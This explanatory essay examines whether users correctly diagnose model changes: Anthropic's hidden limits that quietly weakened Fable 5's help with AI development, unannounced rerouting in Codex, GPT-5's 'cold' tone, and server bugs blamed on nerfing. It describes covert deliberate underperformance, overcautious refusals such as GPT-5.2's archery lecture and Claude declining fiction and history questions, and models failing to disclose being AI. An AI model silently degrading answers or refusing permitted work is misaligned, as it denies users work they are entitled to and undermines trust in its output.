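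Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. On June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, with flagged requests falling back openly to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's revised system card lists the new behaviour under June 11.

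Critics who quoted the card understood the mechanism correctly, because Anthropic had described it to them, but they disputed the motive. According to the card, Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. A spokesperson later told Fortune that the company also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies had used safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI down, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

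Howard's test would be decisive if Anthropic's only stated concern were the overall speed of progress, but the company was also worried about who made the progress and with what safeguards. Restricting rivals while continuing its own work is consistent with that concern. It is also what a company would do to protect its lead, and Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic could have had both motives, and there is no public evidence of how much each one counted. Without evidence that the critics were wrong, their view can't be called a misattribution, and the dispute about motive remains unresolved.

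Some of the errors about the mechanism came from the press. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes researchers discovering that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes a switch to a less capable model. The original card had ruled this out, and quiet rerouting would arguably have been milder, since Opus 4.8 would at least have answered at its full ability. Others probably overestimated how far the limits reached. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, joked that Fable 5 would refuse to help with AI for cancer and become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The refusal fits the visible biology filter, but the weaker help would occur only if the project involved something like building a large language model.

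### The case for hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. It said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let the company release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

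Suppose an engineer at a rival lab wants help speeding up a training run. If the engineer sees a notice that the model's help has been limited, they can reword the request and try again, learning a little more each time about what the filter catches. The filter then has to catch the reworded requests too, many of which will look like a student's coursework or an ordinary programming job. Without a notice, the engineer gets mediocre code and may blame a badly written prompt, so the filter can stay narrow enough not to affect the student.

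The argument is sound but incomplete, because a capable rival has other ways to probe. The engineer can run the code, time it, and compare it with another model's. Hiding the limit makes probing slower and more expensive but not impossible, and Anthropic had already announced that the limit existed.

A hidden limit works only if the person it targets blames the wrong thing, and a filter error misleads an innocent person in the same way. Biologists could report false positives in June because they saw the notice, but a student whose answer was quietly weakened would not have known there was anything to report. The people best placed to notice false positives would therefore have been largely unable to check Anthropic's expectation that there would be very few.

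The main objection to hidden limits is their effect on users whose requests aren't limited. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) accepts Anthropic's reasoning about evasion but concludes that a company can't hide such limits, because users would begin to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. Mowshowitz thinks that openly downgrading 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, would do less damage than making people worry about 3% of them. The 0.3% and 3% figures are illustrative. If 5% of Fable 5's answers disappointed people for ordinary reasons, a million requests would produce 50,000 poor answers, compared with at most 300 weakened by the hidden limits. Almost everyone who suspected sabotage would be wrong, and none of them could check. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be well above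 0.03%.

Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company invisibly limits some answers, since training alone makes models avoid certain subjects. This weakens any claim that Anthropic had crossed a clear line. But training affects all users of a model alike, so they can learn how it behaves by comparing results. Fable 5's limits would have applied to only some requests, so two users comparing results could have concluded that one of them was imagining the problem.

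When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. By September, AI development was among the areas with the lowest rates, so the extra false positives may have been largely temporary, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show this.

### Ways of telling users

When companies switch or limit a model, they can say nothing, answer when someone asks, label the affected message, or send a code that software can read. The choice determines what a user can find out after a bad answer.

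| Form of notice | Example | What the user can find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fable 5's original limits on AI development | Nothing from the answer itself | Any poor answer could be a limited one |
| Answer on request | ChatGPT's safety routing | The active model, if the user thinks to ask | The question may go to a different model |
| Label on the message | Fable 5's visible fallbacks | That a switch happened, and to which model | It helps people probe the filter |
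| Machine-readable reason | Refusal categories in Anthropic's API | The type of rule involved | App users may never see it |

Without notice, even experts struggle to detect a model switch. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that secretly answers some API requests with a cheaper model, and notes that no single response can reveal this. A tester has to collect many responses and look for ones that would be unusual for the advertised model. A hidden system prompt or a change in how randomly the model picks its words can also make responses look unusual, but these settings shift the whole batch, while a substitute model produces odd responses scattered among normal ones. The method's evaluation used 143,955 responses, and a subscriber with one disappointing reply has no comparable evidence.

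Asking the model is unreliable because models don't always answer questions about themselves truthfully. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. They were less likely to do so when given a longer description of a character to play. When the prompts worked against disclosure, models disclosed less than a quarter of the time, and often never, even with an added instruction to be open. Naming a model version is a different task, and a company can make it easier by giving the model the name. But an answer generated by the model is still weaker evidence than a label added by the app.

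In 2026, OpenAI's programming tool Codex switched some users to a different model, at first without notifying them. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* had warned that automated monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity might affect legitimate developers. On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different partway through the day. They turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, as they described in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. OpenAI planned to add notifications for rerouted users, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex showed a notice and recorded the model in its logs.

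The subscriber in February diagnosed the switch correctly because the log showed which model was used, but logs can also be misleading. In a later thread, *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, a user who had selected GPT-5.5 found smaller models in their usage record and took this as proof that OpenAI was silently downgrading them. Another forum member replied that some helper features, including memory, use small models. If that is the explanation, GPT-5.5 may still have been doing the main work. No one in the thread settled the question, since a list of models doesn't show what each one was used for.

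An accurate notice can still leave users unsure what triggered it. By mid-2026, OpenAI was showing some Codex users a message that their request needed additional safety checks, with the option of retrying on a faster, less capable model. It promised not to "silently switch models" through this control. But either the current request or a recent history of potentially risky requests can trigger the checks, and a user with such a history may have every request checked for a while. Someone who asks Codex to rename a file could therefore see the message because of earlier requests and waste time looking for a problem with the current one.

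Under Anthropic's revised arrangement for Fable 5, app users see which model answered, and developers who use the API get a refusal with a structured category, which their software can record or display. An app built on Fable 5 could still discard the category and show its customers only an error, so they would again have to guess the cause.

### Whether a notice improves understanding

Experiments on notices have mostly measured whether people like them, remember them or act on them. These measures don't show whether a notice leads users to the right cause, but the results suggest its effects may be modest.

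Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate 18 responses each. Some saw occasional refusals and others saw frequent ones, with or without a reason. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety. When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Giving reasons did not change how people rated the system overall. If safety refusals work the same way, an explanation helps people who are rarely blocked far more than people who are blocked on nearly every question.

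*Safety Nudges* (2026) compared how people responded to chatbot replies that an automated system had flagged, with the warning either hidden or shown. People asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of replies with hidden warnings and 10.8% of replies with visible ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so perhaps many people ignore the warnings.

People may also misremember whether they saw a notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI later recalled it, but so did 29.5% of those who had seen no label. A user's memory of a notice is therefore weak evidence that the company gave one, and a screenshot or log is much better.

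A label saying which model answered can also affect how people judge the answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Telling users that a weaker model answered could make a good reply seem worse, which gives companies a reason to leave the label off.

The refusals people dislike least may also be hard to notice. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate different responses to requests that a model might refuse. Giving general information without the actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But users who aren't told what was left out may think the answer is the best the model can do.

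## Complaints that ChatGPT had turned cold

A change of tone is harder to trace than a refusal or a switch of model, because nothing on the screen marks it and the reply may still be correct. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users called the new model cold, and some said it had lost its empathy. OpenAI had made a safety fix that could make the model seem colder, but it had changed many other things at the same time.

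### How safety fixes change a reply

A user might tell a chatbot, "I'm so done. I quit my job today and I'm going to write my novel." A sycophantic model might answer, "That took real courage, and the world needs your book!"

Training against sycophancy removes enthusiastic praise. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to steer its training and system prompts away from such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then using the score as a reward signal to discourage flattery. Someone who tells ChatGPT they have quit their job to write a novel might now read, "Congratulations. How many months can you go without a salary?" This is probably more useful, but someone who wanted to share a happy moment may find it flat.

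Hedging means surrounding an answer with caveats, such as "I can't give financial advice, and everyone's situation is different, but here are some general points about leaving a job." OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as much as its safety rules allow in cases where earlier models would have refused outright. This should reduce refusals, but a model that gives only a partial answer may spend several sentences explaining what it left out.

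"I'm so done" could come from someone who is fed up with a job or someone who is suicidal. A model trained to take no chances might write, "It sounds like you're carrying a lot. Are you having thoughts of hurting yourself?" and add a helpline number. That question could matter enormously to a person in danger, but the novelist is more likely to feel misunderstood.

One reply can contain all of these changes, so a user who finds it cold can't easily tell which of them is responsible.

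### What users missed about GPT-4o

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post for signs that the writer relied on GPT-4o as a tool or felt attached to it. About 13% of the posts showed reliance and 27% showed attachment, including 6% that showed both. People who relied on the model had learned its quirks and built their work around them, and one called it a partner in a creative business. Others had named it and treated it as a friend, and one user wrote of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

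The figure for reliance probably overstates how many people missed a work tool. Lai's appendix lists only 55 posts about productivity and one about decision-making. Lai also counted 143 posts about feeling valued or understood as reliance. At least 136 of the 192 reliance posts therefore seem to have qualified on that basis alone, and they too were largely about GPT-4o's manner.

Users also complained separately about losing a choice, since OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for most users when it introduced GPT-5. Lai used a word list to find 72 posts that made this complaint explicitly. Of these, 30.6% also used the language of rights, such as choice or consent, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. Among posts with words like "forced", the share was 51.6%, though that is only 16 of 31 posts. The language of grief and friendship was about equally common whether or not people mentioned losing a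 choice. Some of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and might have arisen even if GPT-5 had sounded exactly like GPT-4o.

These posts can't show how ChatGPT's users felt in general. They came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Anyone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Reactions also seem to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but 38% of the English ones. Only six of the 150 were mainly about how well the models performed.

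Neither Lai nor Naito counted the causes people named. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025) reports that some users linked the shorter, duller answers to cost cutting, and one user whose post Lai reproduces calls OpenAI greedy. Many others describe a loss without naming a cause, so they haven't misattributed it.

### Which changes were for safety

The sycophancy training was the main safety fix that could have made GPT-5 seem colder in August. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Someone who used ChatGPT every day could easily notice a drop that large. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*,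 OpenAI had also recently added a warning about overuse, which may have annoyed the same people.

Making GPT-5 the default was a product decision, and the new model's formal manner also seems to have been partly separate from the safety work. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reproduces an August 15 statement in which OpenAI said it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it "too formal". OpenAI said it was adding small touches such as "Good question" and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, some of the coldness was a matter of style that OpenAI could change without undoing the safety fix. But OpenAI published no figures with the statement, and "Good question" could be either warmth or mild flattery.

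OpenAI released its main update to how ChatGPT responds to distress later, on October 3, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's tests, the default model's score for handling mental health conversations rose from 0.273 in the August 15 version to 0.926, and its score for handling emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 0.507 to 0.976. This update can't explain the complaints from August, but it could well have contributed to complaints made after it.

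OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, a model it had promoted as warmer, and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder reports that many users thought stricter safety rules had made the newer models distant, and some compared them to a therapist trying too hard to stay emotionally detached. Users said that venting about work or describing violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game could change how the model behaved.

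The forum users who blamed safety changes for ChatGPT's coldness were at least partly right. OpenAI had trained the default model to respond differently when people relied on it emotionally, and it was also using safety routing. Most users may not have shared this view, since the forum attracts enthusiasts who follow every model change. But the complaint was widespread enough that we can't describe users in general as unaware of it.

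### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Complaints about lost empathy returned in early 2026, as OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, expecting GPT-4o to score higher than its successors. They compared it with GPT-5-mini and with o4-mini, a small reasoning model they had included because of a configuration error.

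A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, each with ten user messages. Eight concerned mental health, including grief, panic attacks and self-harm, and six concerned companionship, such as a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot. The researchers ran each scenario five times on each model, which produced 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures, taking the earlier conversation into account.

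| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

A p-value of 0.115 means that differences at least this large would appear in about one in nine such tests even if the models were equally empathetic. In the mental health scenarios alone, the difference in empathy was significant (p = 0.023), but GPT-4o scored lowest, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the complaints.

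The changes in safety were larger, especially in the middle of conversations. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the scenario with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10.

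GPT-4o was better at avoiding risky advice. In the panic attack scenario, it scored 9.68 for advice safety, against 7.64 for GPT-5-mini. All the models gave in when a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, with GPT-4o averaging 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a different change for a loss of empathy. Users had moved from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes said too much. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable, so it produced occasional moments of deep understanding that people remembered, and that its tendency to send people to a doctor may have felt like care.

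The evidence for those memorable moments is weak. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63. GPT-4o was much less consistent at detecting crises, but that doesn't show that its best replies were unusually warm.

The main finding on empathy also depends on whether the scale could detect the difference users had in mind. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to rate an exceptionally warm reply above a merely sympathetic one. The researchers had also instructed every model to "be warm", which may have reduced the usual differences in their manner. Sample size is less of a concern. If the conversations are treated as independent, the published averages and spreads put GPT-5-mini's empathy score between 0.1 points below GPT-4o's and 0.3 above it. A large loss of empathy, as this judge measures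 it, is therefore unlikely in these scenarios.

The judge itself is harder to assess. It runs on EmpathyC, a platform owned by the first author's company, and nobody had yet validated its scores against ratings by human experts. Keeman and Keeman disclose this, and they report a result that contradicted their expectation. But they also cite research in which apologetic wording strongly swayed AI judges of safety. Their judge could similarly give high scores to stock phrases of sympathy that a person would find hollow. The crisis detection scores come from the same judge, though a gap as wide as 3.6 to 7.8 is less likely to be an artefact of scores clustering on the scale.

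Keeman and Keeman also didn't test the models that most of the complaints were about. OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor, but they tested GPT-5-mini through the API, which at launch offered the reasoning models. The mini version of those succeeded o4-mini. They describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but at GPT-5's launch, ChatGPT switched to mini models only after people had reached their usage limits. The version of GPT-4o they tested dates from August 2024, and the model in ChatGPT was updated after that. Their GPT-5-mini dates from August 2025, before the October distress update. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved very differently in the app and through the API, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to ChatGPT.

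The advice safety result points to the same problem. GPT-5-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to give direct advice, but many users of the newer ChatGPT models complained of too much caution. Either the complaints were badly mistaken or, more likely, GPT-5-mini didn't behave like the models those people were using.

The rubric defines empathy as attunement to the user's emotions, validating them and reflecting them back, but users in Lai's study also missed a familiar personality, creative replies and a sense of continuity. Someone who has talked to "Rui" for months may find a new model cold even if it identifies every feeling correctly, and a ten-message script with a stranger can't test this. The rubric also doesn't measure sycophancy, which fell sharply between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, according to OpenAI's figures. Users who missed being praised and agreed with may have mistakenly called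 this a loss of empathy, but they were describing a real change.

Keeman and Keeman give us reason to doubt that OpenAI's models had generally become worse at acknowledging feelings, but they don't show that ChatGPT users were wrong about warmth. A better test would be to show people unlabelled replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 as they ran in ChatGPT, and ask which seemed warmer and why.

### "Preachy" models in 2026

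Many of the complaints about ChatGPT in early 2026 were that it lectured people or soothed them when they hadn't asked for it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes ChatGPT feel less ‘cringe’ with GPT-5.3 Instant update* (2026) reports that a growing number of users found it "stiff" and overbearing in everyday conversation. On March 3, OpenAI largely agreed in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). It acknowledged feedback that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely have answered and could seem "overly cautious or preachy", and it admitted that the tone could feel "cringe".

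OpenAI published replies from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant to the same questions. In one example, a user asks for help calculating trajectories for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant offers to explain the physics but declines to help with hitting a real target. It suggests using fictional numbers, then asks whether the question is for a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and gives a worked example. OpenAI says the older model's long preamble was an attempt to explain its safety boundaries, so a user who blamed safety for this answer would have been right.

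Another user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI calls this unnecessary and unhelpful, and presents the GPT-5.3 reply as going straight to the answer. The reassurance in that reply is less abrupt, but there is still plenty of it. The first sentence tells the user that there usually isn't something wrong with people who struggle to date there, and the reply later adds that this is "not a personal failure".

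OpenAI doesn't explain where this habit came from. The October training on distress is a plausible source, because the company also wanted to cut back the phrase "Stop. Take a breath.", which someone might say to a person who is panicking. But GPT-5.2 was a newer model, and no public evidence connects its habit to that training.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show how often the company adjusted the tone of ChatGPT's everyday models in the first half of 2026:

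| Date | Model | What OpenAI said about the update |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational and better at adapting its tone |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better follow-up tone and fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
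| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy answers |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better at adapting when users push back |

None of these entries attributes the earlier tone to a safety fix. The March 3 entry mentions caveats and dead ends, but only the longer announcement connects them to safety boundaries. Someone who read only the changelog would know that OpenAI kept adjusting the tone, but not why people had found it preachy. OpenAI had also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm in December 2025, so by 2026 two people using the same model could have been getting replies in noticeably different tones.

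The June entry concerns stubbornness, the opposite risk to sycophancy. OpenAI wanted the model to adapt when a user objected "instead of repeating its original approach". This should help when the user has clarified a request or spotted a mistake, but if the user is wrong, a model that changes its answer to please them is being sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't say in the entry how it distinguishes between these cases, and a user who loses an argument with ChatGPT may call it stubborn whether or not its answer was right.

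Claude drew similar complaints that summer. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a writer describes asking for help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused to present such claims about a real religion as fact, even after the writer explained that the story was fiction. The writer says Claude also resisted a question about Zoroaster's influence on Judaism and some financial planning.

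The writer first noticed the change after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, and suspected that the company had tightened its guardrails to satisfy the US government. Anthropic did introduce a stricter classifier before Fable 5 returned, but it was for cybersecurity, which has little to do with religious fiction. The writer also had trouble with several other Claude models. A hidden reminder triggered by a classifier could still have made Claude more guarded, but the article includes no evidence of one and no explanation from Anthropic.

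The writer's retest weakens the theory further. When the writer repeated the same prompts in a new conversation with Sonnet 5, the model went along with the story. Only one of about half a dozen later chats produced real pushback. This looks more like ordinary variation between answers than a fixed rule against the subject, though it doesn't rule out a change that made refusals more common.

The writer was more accurate about another story, set on a planet around a real star. Fable 5 passed questions about alien biology to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the writer correctly blamed Fable 5's sensitivity to biology. But Opus 4.8 then narrowed the request to keep it "safe", so the cautious answer had a different cause from the switch.

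## Bugs and product changes mistaken for deliberate weakening

Claude's performance declined in late summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Neither decline had anything to do with safety, but many users suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose. Anthropic published the dates and causes of both, so the two episodes show how well users diagnose a fault when no safety fix is involved.

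### The server bugs of 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

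A conversation sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while on Amazon's cloud service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18%. Two developers could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of whether Claude had got worse.

The second bug began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on some of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

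The third bug affected how Claude selects words. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate search to find those quickly. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the search drop the most likely token. If Claude was completing "The capital of France is", "Paris" could be missing from the options. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August 26, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too.

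Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, and reports from different platforms seemed to contradict one another.

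Meanwhile, users speculated that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. They had some reason to, since Anthropic had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, as Todd Underwood, its head of reliability, acknowledged in a post that InfoQ quotes. Anthropic denied the speculation on its status page on September 9 and thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

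Outsiders can't fully check that denial, because Anthropic holds the server records. But the symptoms fit bugs much better than rationing. Putting Thai characters in an English answer saves no computing power, and rationing that affected 0.8% of one model's requests for over three weeks would have saved very little. Anthropic also fixed the word selection bug by switching to an exact search, which made its servers slightly less efficient.

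An earlier reassurance may have made the denial harder to believe. After complaints about Claude 3 in April 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton wrote that the model file never changes and that every server runs the same software, adding, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The 2025 bugs showed that answers can get worse even when the model file stays the same, because the software and chips that run the model also affect what it writes.

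### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code the following spring had different causes, all in the product built around the model. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the app appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster. The company explained the change in a message in the app and later added reminders that users could raise the setting, but most users left it at medium. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

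Anthropic introduced the caching bug on March 26. Its servers keep a temporary copy of each conversation, called a cache, so they don't have to process the whole conversation again with every message. If the user is away long enough, the copy expires and the next message requires that full processing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which 900,000 tokens would need processing again. To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn.

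Suppose a developer went to lunch while Claude was halfway through repairing a payment system. Because of the bug, Claude could still see afterwards which lines it had edited but had lost most of its reasons for editing them, so it might undo a repair it had made that morning. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, who took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10.

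The repeated deletions also stopped the servers from reusing the cache properly, which Anthropic thinks is why some people's usage limits ran out unexpectedly fast. By coincidence, it had announced on the same day, March 26, that subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster on weekday mornings. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that Anthropic openly made this change in response to demand and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would otherwise have avoided. Someone who ran out of usage the next morning could not tell whether the announced change, the bug or both were responsible.

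The last change came on April 16, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. The new model was wordy, so the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and, for most tasks, final responses to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on April 20.

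### What Claude Code users got right

Users were right that quality had fallen and that a deliberate change by Anthropic had contributed to it, since the company knew that medium effort would make the model somewhat less intelligent. The dispute was about Anthropic's motive. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, much of the speculation was that Anthropic wanted to control costs or free up computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic denied both.

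The cost theory is more plausible than the denial suggests. Lower effort, deleted reasoning and shorter replies would all have reduced the tokens that Anthropic's servers had to process or produce. Anthropic presented the first two mainly as ways to make Claude faster and stretch subscribers' limits, but they would also have saved computing power, which the company was short of at the time. In a statement to Fortune, Anthropic described its infrastructure as "stretched", particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

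None of this shows that Anthropic secretly weakened the model. It had announced the effort change, and the caching bug wasted computing power. The only public evidence for the Mythos theory is the timing. Outsiders don't have the records needed to settle it, which would show how Anthropic divided its computing power that spring.

Nolan reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then defended some of the changes as benefiting users. By the time it published a full explanation on April 23, some customers had cancelled and many felt "gaslit".

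The explanation may also be incomplete. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that Claude's reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied on Hacker News that a February update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface, so saved transcripts would contain less of it even if the model was thinking just as much. This is a good objection to the 67% figure, but Laurenzo also found that Claude's ratio of file reads to edits had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0, and hiding the reasoning wouldn't change that.

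Cherny named another possible cause. On February 9, Opus 4.6 started using adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's April explanation doesn't list this change among the causes. The change may have been harmless, but Laurenzo's dates fit it better than they fit the caching bug.

### BridgeMind's retest of Opus 4.6

On April 12, amid these complaints, a company called BridgeMind wrote that "CLAUDE OPUS 4.6 IS NERFED," using gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. It presented as proof two runs of its test of how often models make things up. Opus 4.6 had scored 83.3% and ranked second the week before, but in the new run it scored 68.3% and ranked tenth.

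BridgeMind's first score came from six tasks and its second from thirty. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, objected and compared only the six tasks used in both runs. On those, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer. If these figures use the same scale as the headline scores, the 24 new tasks averaged about 64%, so most of the fall came from adding harder tasks. The scales may differ slightly, though, since Calcraft's 87.6% doesn't match BridgeMind's original 83.3% for what should be the same six tasks.

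The date weakens the claim further. By April 12, Anthropic had restored high effort and fixed the caching bug, and it didn't add the harmful line to the system prompt until April 16. None of the three known faults was active if BridgeMind used an up-to-date version of Claude Code, and none ever applied if it used the API. Claude Code users had good reason to complain that month, but this result wasn't evidence for their complaints. It also doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was unchanged, since six tasks run once each could miss a substantial decline.

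### Reports of a "lobotomized" ChatGPT

In September 2025, Reddit users complained that ChatGPT had suddenly become stupid. One said that when they asked about a hot spot on their arm, it told them they were dying. Futurism's *Users Are Saying ChatGPT Has Been Lobotomized by a Secret New Update* collected these posts and reported that some people blamed safety changes OpenAI had made after the suicides of users who had talked extensively with the chatbot. One user thought the model was "compensating for restrictions, not reasoning better".

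OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT handled safety. That month it announced parental controls and a system to give under-18s a more restricted version, and it had begun testing safety routing. Later evidence also suggests that ChatGPT's handling of people in crisis changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that an MIT lab also found the new model much better in simulated mental health crises.

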